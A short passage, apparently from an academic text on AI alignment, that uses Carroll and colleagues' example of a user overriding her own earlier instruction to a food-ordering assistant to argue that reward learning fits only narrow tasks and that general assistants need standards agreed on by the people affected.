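Carroll and colleagues give an example that a fixed part plus a task part seems to misdescribe. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. A learner that treats health as θ* and the order as R would weigh one against the other, so a large enough appetite would outweigh health. But Alice first asked the assistant to disregard her appetite, and then asked it to disregard that request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues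 therefore limit reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to make trade-offs, such as choosing a route for an errand. For a general assistant, they propose standards for how a good assistant should act in such cases, which the people affected would have to negotiate and agree on.
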